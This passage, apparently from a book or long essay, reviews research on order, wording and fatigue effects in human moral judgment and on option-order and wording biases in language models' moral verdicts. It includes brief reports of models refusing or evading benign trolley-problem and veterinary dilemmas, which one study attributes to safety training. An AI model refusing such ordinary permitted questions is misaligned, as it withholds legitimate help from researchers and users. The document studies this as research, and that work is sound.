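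In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) made a model more consistent while trying to improve its moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that each contained two incompatible duties. A small version of Google's Gemma model then generated arguments about each dilemma based on various ethical theories. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it chose. The researchers hoped that a model that produced better arguments would also make better judgments.

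Training made the model's verdicts less dependent on the order of the options, but its moral judgment did not improve to match. On a separate set of morally ambiguous cases, reversing the order changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% afterwards. When people described a personal conflict, it sided with the narrator whichever party was telling the story in 44% of cases, hardly less than before. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%. Someone who had measured only the effect of option order would have thought that the model's moral judgment was improving. This is one small model, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded good arguments rather than correct verdicts, so another kind of training might do better.

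## Order, fatigue and selective attention in human moral judges

People's moral verdicts depend on order, at least for some cases, and psychologists have measured by how much. Their results are a basis for judging a model that looks like a poor moral judge because it changes one verdict in seven when a researcher swaps two options.

They have mostly used trolley problems. In the version known as Switch, a runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the wagon, which kills him. Most people accept diverting the wagon and reject pushing the man. Some philosophers justify this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side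 effect. Push uses the man's body as the means of stopping the wagon, whereas the rescue in Switch would work just as well if the side track were empty.

### Philosophers on the trolley problem

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of such pairs for professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures for the other academics were 55% and 71%. For the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 50% and 75%.

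At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect holds. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen Push first. The questionnaire also contained a pair of cases about moral luck, for example a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the two cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers were often finding principles to rationalise verdicts that order had already influenced. This would be a serious fault in reflective equilibrium, because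 a person's final principle would depend on which case she thought of first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever drops a person in front of the wagon. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case.

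Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so order alone moved it from mildly good to very slightly bad. Cohen's *d* divides a difference like this by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The order effect was 0.62 for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. It was about the same size in philosophers as in everyone else. The instructions to reflect doubled the median time people spent on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds, but did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they already had a stable opinion about it were just as susceptible to the order effect.

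But the effect on the principle did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. The new questionnaire differed from the original in several ways, including extra cases before the question about the principle. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. So we have much better evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts than that it changes their principles.

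The same study found an even larger effect of wording. Participants imagined a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving them all. Only 32% of philosophers gambled when the options described how many people would "be saved", but 79% did when the same options described how many would "die". *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Only the disaster wording clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople's answers also depended on whether a question mentioned five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed. The philosophers seemed to resist this effect, but Wiegmann concedes that this finding is less secure, because the laypeople's result would not survive a correction for the number of tests.

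### Why approval falls more easily than it rises

In 2012, Wiegmann and colleagues described an asymmetry in order effects. People approve less of a normally acceptable act if they first judge one they find unacceptable, but judging the acceptable act first does little to improve their opinion of the unacceptable one. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) found the same pattern in 162 people. Switch became less acceptable after Push (*d* = 0.60), while ratings of Push did not detectably change. The asymmetry isn't absolute, because in the much larger 2015 sample Push looked slightly less bad after Switch (5.2 instead of 5.5).

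One explanation is that imagining yourself pushing a man to his death produces a strong emotional aversion, which lingers and makes the next case seem worse. If Switch comes first, people calmly compare five deaths with one, but they lose that calm when they imagine pushing someone.

Wiegmann and Waldmann proposed instead that the first case draws attention to part of the causal structure of the second. In Push, a single causal path runs from the push to the man's death to the rescue of the five. Switch has two paths, because diverting the wagon saves the five and, separately, kills the one. Someone who has just judged Push is thinking about the path from the act to a death, so she notices that path more in Switch. Someone who has just judged Switch is thinking about a path from the act to the rescue that doesn't pass through a death. Push has no such path, so her judgment of Switch doesn't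 carry over to it.

To separate the explanations, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case in which a bystander pushes five people off the track to safety, and the train goes on to kill someone further along. If the unpleasantness of pushing carried over, this case and Push should have affected each other, but they did not. Mihailov and colleagues next replaced Push with a remotely operated trapdoor. Order still changed the gap between people's ratings of the two cases, but had no clear effect on the ratings of either case alone. Order effects evidently do not require physical contact. The trapdoor result is weak evidence for this on its own, but in the very similar Drop case of 2015, the proportion of people who rated Drop the same as Switch rose from 46% to 70% when Drop came first.

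Order effects do not require a human victim either. Mihailov and colleagues asked 311 people whether someone should break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup at a toy truck. Participants found diverting less acceptable after considering throwing, and throwing more acceptable after considering diverting. A lingering horror of killing seems unlikely to explain this. But the causal account had predicted an effect in only one direction, and Mihailov and colleagues admit that they cannot explain why it went both ways.

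### How many verdicts would have changed

An average shift does not show how many people would have given a different answer, and that number bears on whether moral judgments are reliable. Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the philosophers who proposed using AI in bioethics, has argued that judgments subject to such effects are unreliable and need independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that their reliability depends on how likely the effect is to change the verdict.

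Demaree-Cotton's example comes from an experiment by Haidt and Baron about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depended on the order, so 78% would have judged the same way in either order. Across the studies she reviewed, about 80% of judgments were stable in this way. The trolley results are similar. Reversing the order of Switch and Push changed the proportion of philosophers who rated them the same by 19 percentage points in 2012.

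This calculation gives only the minimum number of judgments that depend on order. Suppose 22 out of 100 people switch from "worse" to "not worse" when the order changes. The totals would be the same if 32 people switched in that direction and 10 in the other, but order would then have determined 42 judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments showing each version to different people cannot accurately measure how common the effects are. Researchers need to test the same people on both versions, as Ruth tested herself by judging her four loans again in reverse order.

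McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, criticise Demaree-Cotton's figure too, along with her selection of studies, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). They combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average *d* of 0.50 in experiments that compared separate groups. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results and leave out null ones reduced the estimate to 0.22, which is small. Their analysis covers only positive and negative wording, such as lives saved and lives lost, so it does not measure the size of order effects, but it suggests that we should expect published order effects to shrink after correction as well.

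Order effects also don't appear everywhere. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that order mattered in a series of dilemmas of a single kind but had no major effect in two other series. Schwitzgebel says he and Cushman chose cases to amplify the effect. "At least a fifth" is therefore a fair estimate for cases on which people waver, but probably too high for moral judgments in general. I doubt many people would change their minds about torturing a child for fun because of what they had just read.

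### When an order effect is a lesson

Sometimes an earlier case influences a later judgment by supplying a reason, so not every such influence is a mistake. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people about a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Nearly everyone rejected this, although it followed from the principle that we should do whatever saves the most lives, which they otherwise strongly endorsed. After judging the case they endorsed the principle less, and the change lasted for several hours. Counterexamples are supposed to prompt this kind of revision in reflective equilibrium. If those people had then judged Switch more harshly than people who had never thought about the surgeon, it would be odd to call the difference a bias.

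Most order experiments can't rule out learning as the explanation. They compare people who judge Switch after Push with people who judge Switch before seeing Push, so the two groups differ in which cases they have considered as well as in the order, as Horne and Livengood pointed out in 2017. A fairer test would show everyone all the cases before asking for final verdicts. The 2012 question about double effect came close to this, because all the philosophers had seen the same cases by the time they answered it. Its result was therefore the hardest to explain by learning, which makes the failure to replicate it in 2015 particularly important.

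*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) adds some evidence from legal cases, in five studies with 1,023 participants, most of them laypeople. In one pair of cases, a hospital patient wants to end his life on the premises so that his organs can save two others. He has multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Across the studies, verdicts on one case in each pair stayed stable while verdicts on the other depended on order, and sometimes a verdict moved further away from the one before it. A wish to look consistent would not by itself produce that shift, but noticing a contrast between the cases might. The researchers also tried, without success, to produce the effect by drawing attention to the information that people had supposedly learned from the earlier case. Learning remains a plausible explanation of some order effects, but it has little direct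 support.

A machine that judges each case in a separate, stateless call cannot carry anything over from earlier cases, so it avoids the bias that carryover can cause but also loses the chance to learn from those cases. Someone would have to consider the cases together afterwards to see what they imply for one another.

### Tired judges

The best-known evidence on fatigue comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. If tiredness or hunger caused this drop, the effect would be much larger than any order effect described above.

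Fatigue probably didn't lower the rate of favourable rulings, at least not by that much. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out the same year that the cases weren't heard in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. In 2016 Glöckner noted that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with quick refusals, even if she isn't tired. His simulations showed that this could produce a substantial part of the decline.

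Later tests have given little support to the underlying ideas. In 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 people, Vohs and colleagues (2021) found an effect close to zero when they tested the idea, once common among psychologists, that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy. Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, examined judgments by staff on a telephone medical advice service. The data favoured no change with tiredness in how much staff relied on their personal defaults or how urgent they rated cases, though the researchers had expected both to increase.

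Nobody has good evidence that ordinary tiredness substantially changes moral verdicts, although judging urgency is not the same as judging right and wrong, and a long enough day must eventually affect anyone's judgment. It is much clearer that fatigue limits how many cases a person can judge than that it distorts her verdicts. Claims about other irrelevant influences also need care. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) notes that research on priming, in which subtle cues are supposed to shift judgments, has had spectacular replication failures, while framing effects have held up well.

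### Choosing the cases

A rested philosopher whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the cases can still mislead herself by considering only cases that favor her theory. Suppose she believes that we should always save the greatest number. She might consider Switch and a doctor who divides a scarce drug among five patients instead of giving it all to one who needs the full dose. Her opponent might consider Push and the surgeon. Both can report their verdicts honestly and still find support for their own theories.

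Cases can also favour a theory because they differ in more ways than the theorist mentions. Push and Switch differ in whether the victim is used as a means, which matters for double effect, but only Push involves physical contact. In the 2015 study the average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Drop uses the victim as a means, as Push does, but with a lever instead of physical contact, so about half the gap between Push and Switch disappears. A theorist who presents only Push and Switch will make the distinction between means and side effects seem about twice as powerful as it does when Drop is compared with Switch.

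This can influence which principles people accept. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had seen Push endorsed double effect, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. The difference was smaller among philosophers and could have been chance. But which case they saw did affect their views about whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them less personally.

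The philosopher Michael Otsuka suspects that something similar has happened in the history of moral philosophy. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the wagon will still kill them unless the body of the person on the side track stops it. Many moral philosophers think diverting the wagon is permissible even here, which is hard to reconcile with double effect. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Otsuka points out that philosophers first met this case alongside the ordinary trolley case. He instead introduced undergraduates to a case like Push, followed by a looping case of his own, and most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was wrong. This was a show of hands in a lecture, so it is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between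 the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended. We don't know how often selection has led moral philosophers astray.

There is therefore good evidence that order and wording affect how people judge cases, but only weak evidence that fatigue does. The effects of order and wording are small to moderate, and largest in cases people are unsure about. Researchers can avoid order effects without AI. Otsuka mentions an online survey by Marc Hauser that counted only the first case each visitor judged, so no earlier case in the survey could influence the verdict. Visitors split evenly on a looping case much like Thomson's. With enough people, researchers could collect verdicts on a great many cases this way, but they would still have to decide which cases to show.

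## Whether language models escape order effects

If a model judges each case in a separate stateless call, the order of the cases can't affect its judgments, but the order of the answer options still can. A prompt that asks for a yes or a no has to mention one of them first, and a model may favour an answer because of its position in the list, which researchers call position bias.

### Yes to both questions

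Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked language models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. According to Huang (2026), whose *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* builds on that study, the models answered yes to both questions or no to both far more often than people do. In those cases, a researcher who had asked only one question would have recorded a clear verdict and missed the contradiction.

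Huang set out to find the cause, which a yes/no question hides. A model that answers "no" to a prompt ending in "yes or no" may be rejecting the act, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last.

The experiment used 20 dilemmas, nearly all in the wording of Cheung and colleagues. They cover sacrificing some people to save others, letting harm happen, redistribution and assisted dying. In each, one course of action, which Huang calls the cost-benefit course, breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good. Ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged the dilemmas with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million stateless calls. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18. Huang points out that making so many calls gives precise answers to those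 18 dilemmas but doesn't increase the number of dilemmas tested.

### Separating a stance from a bias

The basic tool is a flip pair, two prompts that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer format. For example, one prompt asks "Do you approve?" and the other "Do you oppose?". Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model supports the cost-benefit course when supporting it takes a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability that it does so when supporting it takes a "no". Huang then calculates a stance *z* and a bias *b*:

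$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Stance and bias both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the approve question 80% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 50% of the time. Its stance is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, which is mild support, and its bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, a pull towards "yes". Using the approve question alone would have put support at 80%, and using the oppose question alone would have put it at 50%. The stance is the average of the two, 65%, rescaled so that an even split is zero.

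| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Stance *z* | Bias *b* | What the answers show |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Mild support and a pull towards "yes" |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0 | The same support and no pull |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | "Yes" to both questions, every time |

In the last row, the model's answers depend on the format without variation, so they give no information about the dilemma. The stance alone would wrongly suggest that the model is divided between the two courses. Anyone who averages over two formats therefore needs to report the bias as well as the average.

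### Position, word and verdict

To separate a pull towards the word "yes" from a pull towards the first option, Huang ran each pair with "yes" first and again with "no" first. A model that likes the word "yes" has a positive bias in both versions. A model that likes the first option has a positive bias when "yes" comes first and a negative one when "no" does. This gives two formulas:

$$\text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}), \qquad \text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}})$$

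Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" first. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, so the model favoured both "no" and whichever option came last. Every dilemma appeared in both an approve and an oppose version, so a judge that treated the two as opposites would say "yes" half the time, whatever its moral views. Huang's figures imply that Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" about 5% of the time when that word came first and about 25% of the time when it came last. The exact sizes of these biases are uncertain because only 43% of the planned comparisons for this configuration produced a full set of readable answers.

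The word term still combines the effect of the word "yes" with the effect of the affirmative verdict it expresses. Huang separated them by asking for letters. Some prompts told the model to answer A for yes and B for no, others reversed the letters, and Huang again varied the question and the order of the options. Any bias that remains after averaging over letters and positions is towards the affirmative verdict itself. Huang calls this bias "verdict attachment".

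GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a yes/no bias of only −0.08, with a word term of −0.03. It would have passed an audit that balanced the questions and the order of the options. But when it answered with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration, so it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. The balanced audit misses this because it measures the pull toward the word "yes" and the pull toward the affirmative verdict together, and the two can cancel if they run in opposite directions. The attachment also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with other labels, such as numbers or plus and minus signs.

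This result may depend on the verbs, though. In a supplementary test, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with a complete question about each of the two courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Approving and opposing also aren't perfect opposites, because someone with mixed feelings about an act could sincerely say yes to both.

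No single correction would fix all the models. With yes/no answers, both Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position bias favoured the last, and the same model could favour the opposite position when the labels changed. Reasoning often reduced bias. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70, and at the maximum setting it almost eliminated Sonnet 4.6's position bias but left its bias about words. However, GPT-5.4-mini went from almost no bias to +0.19 when Huang turned on a little reasoning. After correcting for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias. The largest biases in the other three were about 0.06 or less, so a model can be almost unaffected by option order.

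### Close calls

These biases mostly affect dilemmas on which the model is nearly undecided. When it strongly supports one course, it supports it in every format. Huang describes this with a standard S-shaped curve:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here θ is how far the model favours the cost-benefit course, which Huang measured separately with ratings, *m* is how strongly the format shifts the answer, and *s* is how gradually the answer changes as θ rises. For an invented model with *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, *p*₊ is 0.62 and *p*₋ is 0.38 on a dilemma where it favours neither course (θ = 0), a bias of 0.24. On a dilemma where it clearly favours the cost-benefit course (θ = 0.8), they are 0.99 and 0.97, so the bias falls to 0.02 although *m* is the same.

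A model can therefore seem consistent because its cases were easy. Gemini 3 Flash had little average bias, but only 3 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also had a small bias, even though 17 of the 18 were close calls for it, which is much better evidence that the format doesn't affect its judgments.

Human order effects are also largest on cases people are unsure about. So adding 100,000 easy cases to an exhaustive test would lower a model's average bias without making any of its verdicts on difficult cases more trustworthy. These are often the cases on which rival principles disagree.

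### Answers without options

In Huang's ratings, the models scored how acceptable each course was instead of answering yes or no. They used scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, with different wordings and with the scale running in either direction. Subtracting one course's rating from the other's gives θ. The typical difference between versions of the question was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, on the same scale from −1 to +1. About 90% of the variation came from the form of the question and 10% from random differences between repeated answers. Asking the question in several forms therefore helps a great deal, while repeating the identical question a thousand more times would remove very little of the variation.

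In another version, the models stated in their own words what they would do, without being given options, and separate language models classified the decisions. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. For each configuration, Huang compared the free-text decisions with the ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was equally high when the free-text decisions were compared with the balanced yes/no stance.

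The most likely explanation is that much of the bias arises in the last step, when the model has to convert its assessment of the dilemma into one of the permitted answers. Free text and ratings both skip that step, and the balanced stance cancels most of its effect. A high correlation shows only that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, so a model could still give the wrong verdict with all three. Huang also didn't alter the stories, so the study can't show whether it matters which course of action a story mentions first.

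### Rewording the trolley problem

Wording can matter more than option order. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) reworded prompts about Switch and Push and gave each version 100 times to four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. The original prompt, taken from an earlier study, said that the model knew the trolley problem, then asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer.

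Replacing "Yes or No" with "No or Yes" changed the share of "yes" answers by at most 12 percentage points. The largest change was on Switch, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 88%. That model also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Counting only "yes" answers can miss an effect of option order. On Push, the reasoning model o3's share of "yes" answers barely changed, but its share of "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%, mainly because it gave fewer refusals.

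Rewording had a much larger effect on GPT-4o. It answered "yes" to the original Switch prompt only 14% of the time, compared with 99% when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible and 100% when he described the scenario instead of naming it. He thinks the original prompt's request for advice triggered the model's safety training, since most of the answers to that prompt were refusals or evasions. Not all such changes are inconsistent, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But describing the scenario leaves the moral question unchanged, so a judge who understood the original prompt should have given the same answer to both versions.

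The results also varied over time, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the software around the model. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had answered "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time.

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) found a similar pattern with 1,730 machine-written dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action 96.1% of the time when the two actions switched order, and 82.7% of the time across all four prompts, which also varied the form of the question. Some of that gap arises because four prompts give the model more chances to change its answer than two do.

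### Earlier questions in the same conversation

These experiments used separate calls. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) instead asked a series of questions within each conversation. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models, with people who had answered the same questions in a 2019 study.

In one scenario, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. People and language models estimated how likely the man was to be the pilot, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. They also estimated how often pilots and flight attendants do this. Asking this last question first changed the models' other estimates but not the people's. In a separate test, people and models rated someone who had claimed that a man doing a job such as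 putting out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman doing the same. The models' ratings depended on whether the man or the woman came first, while the people's did not.

In a version about a doctor and a nurse, question order affected people as well as the models, with an effect size of 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. This effect size measures how consistently answers in one order exceed answers in the other, not by how much. Claude estimated 100% every time in one order and typically 95% in the other, so the difference was very consistent but amounted to about five percentage points.

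The researchers rearranged questions about a single situation, or the people in it, so these results are not strictly about option order or case order. They do suggest that an earlier question can affect a model's answer to a later one.

Experiments that reorder several moral dilemmas within one conversation seem to be rare. Yuan and colleagues came close by showing models one, five or ten dilemmas with the decisions filled in, followed by a new dilemma. They wanted to see whether the models would pick up the values behind the decisions, and found that stating the preferred value worked better. This tests learning from examples, and the models had not judged the earlier dilemmas themselves.

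*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) also presented each dilemma on its own. The dilemmas set honesty against a personal cost, such as losing a raise by giving a colleague credit. When the researchers reworded the dilemmas and sometimes swapped the options, dishonest recommendations changed much more often than honest ones.

It would be easy to test the effect of case order directly. Researchers could give a model Switch and then Push in one conversation, reverse the order in another, and compare the verdicts with those it gives when each case appears in its own conversation. Until someone does this with current models, we will know much less about how case order affects them than about how it affects people.

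### Bringing the cases together

Researchers can also correct for option order by counterbalancing, which means asking each question once in each order and averaging the answers, as Huang's *z* does. For two options, this only doubles the number of calls. But it cancels only the effects of features that the researcher thinks to vary. And if a model's verdict on a case reverses with the order of the options, the model has no stable verdict on that case. In 1951, Rawls required considered judgments to be stable, so such a verdict should not count for or against a principle.

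Reflective equilibrium requires comparing verdicts as well as collecting them. Ines rejected an exception for broken promises that nobody discovers, because she saw that it would also excuse the borrower from repaying the friend who had forgotten the loan. A stateless call about the flowers would not include the loan case, so somebody has to put both cases in the same prompt or give the verdicts to a program that compares them.

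Tests by Wasson and colleagues show how order effects can return when cases share a prompt. They asked models which of two wrongs was worse, so reversing the order of the cases also reversed the order of the answer options. They tested five models at six levels of severity, each time comparing the rankings of seven kinds of wrong that the two orders produced. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one comparison for Grok, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad. Each ranking combined 21 verdicts and one changed verdict could alter it, so these results don't show that most individual verdicts changed. GPT-5.2 did best, with no change at three of the six levels.

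Counterbalancing works for pairs too, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing 1,000 cases two at a time takes 499,500 pairs, or 999,000 prompts with both orders. Comparing 100,000 cases takes about ten billion prompts. Putting more cases in each prompt reduces the number of prompts but increases the number of possible orders. Ten cases can appear in 3,628,800 orders. Researchers could estimate the average effect from a random sample of orders, though they might miss an order that has an unusual effect.

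An ordinary program avoids this problem if the principle stays fixed. It can store 100,000 verdicts, check each against what the principle implies, and find the same counterexamples in any order. Order matters again when a model revises the principle as it goes along. Suppose it starts from the rule that people should always keep their promises, judges the flowers first, and decides that the man may stop bringing them. It then adds an exception for broken promises that nobody discovers. The forgotten loan conflicts with that exception, and the model might limit it to promises that don't involve money. If it had judged the loan first, it might have rejected the exception immediately, as Ines did. Even if each call is stateless and contains no earlier cases, the revised principle still carries their influence forward. In formal models of reflective equilibrium, the end point can also depend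 on the path taken.

Unlike a philosopher, a language model can start again without remembering its previous attempt. Researchers could therefore shuffle the cases, have the model revise its principle from the beginning, and repeat this a hundred times, which none of the experiments above did. If the model reached the same principle every time, they would have good evidence that case order had not determined the result. If it reached several principles, they could see which parts depended on the order and examine the cases responsible.

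## Whether language models attend to everything that matters in a case

A model could reach the same principle in a hundred runs with the cases shuffled and still have missed something important in them. Priya's counterexample depended on one fact, that the mugger used a threat to get the promise. A judge who overlooked the threat would see an ordinary promise to pay £50, whatever order the cases came in.

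Such a judge lacks moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. The threat is relevant, while the weather and the mugger's coat are not. A judge who gave the coat as much weight as the threat would judge badly despite overlooking nothing. So even if properly programmed AI overlooks no information, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect, that isn't quite enough for it to judge well.

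### Cases with the clues taken out

Readers usually get much help from written test cases in picking out what matters. Their writers leave out most of the irrelevant details, choose words like "steal" and "lie", and finish with a question that makes the choice explicit. Readers also assume that the details in a short story are there for a reason. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without this help.

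They divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and saying what further information would help. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did all five for 12 cases from published datasets, and so did lay people recruited online. Then 590 other people compared the answers two at a time. From their choices the researchers estimated a coefficient β for each model, with the lay people's answers fixed at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the lay answer is

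$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

Assessors would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a lay answer about 58% of the time on the task of identifying relevant features (β = 0.33). Three other models also beat the lay answers on this task, and no model did significantly worse than the lay answers on any of the five tasks.

A second experiment used 12 new cases drawn from unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details included. The researchers also recruited professional philosophers. On identifying features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 0.14 to −0.35, so assessors would prefer its answer to a lay person's only 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did worse than the lay people, and the other three models did about as well. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the lay people in explaining why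 features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task.

The irrelevant details may have caused the decline, but they were not the only change. Models may have seen the published cases during training, but they can't have memorised answers to the unpublished ones. The lay answers were also different, and because β measures a model against them, better lay answers would lower every model's score. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Assessors may also have responded to style. Lazar, who worked on the study, now says that 12 cases were too few.

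He nevertheless claims in his essay that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features of written cases. These experiments don't show that, because the first included no philosophers, and in the second no model identified features significantly better than lay people did.

### A thousand cases from a grid

The same group's next test, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), compared each model with itself rather than with humans. Adding irrelevant material to a case doesn't change what matters in it, so a sensitive judge should list the same relevant features as before.

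To get a wide range of cases, the researchers built a grid of moral concerns and social domains. The concerns came from moral foundations theory, which sorts them into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a good and a bad pole, such as care and harm, which makes ten poles. Pairing poles from different foundations gives 40 combinations, and adding the single poles makes 50. The four social domains were personal relationships, work, society and its institutions, and the treatment of outsiders. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 cases to fill the 200 cells. An automatic filter rejected 318, mainly because they had too little of the right moral vocabulary. The researchers kept 1,000 of the rest, about five per cell, favouring the clearest examples.

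In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to read a letter from the eldest relative and divide up the care of its ageing members. Anika wants to hire an agency instead, partly because the ritual pushes the same women into unpaid work. The cluttered version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass. In other versions, the case is unchanged but follows an unrelated chat or short story, which can be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant.

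Eight models from early 2026, all set to reason at length, listed the relevant features in every version. A separate program then turned each feature into a series of numbers, giving similar numbers to features with similar meanings, and scored how close pairs of features were, with 1 as a perfect match. To compare two lists, the researchers matched each feature on one list with the closest feature on the other and averaged the scores.

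In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction, the distraction changed how many features the model listed. The distractions had little effect on the content of the lists. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller model from 2024 scored about as low as lists for unrelated cases under several distractions, so the measure can detect a failure.

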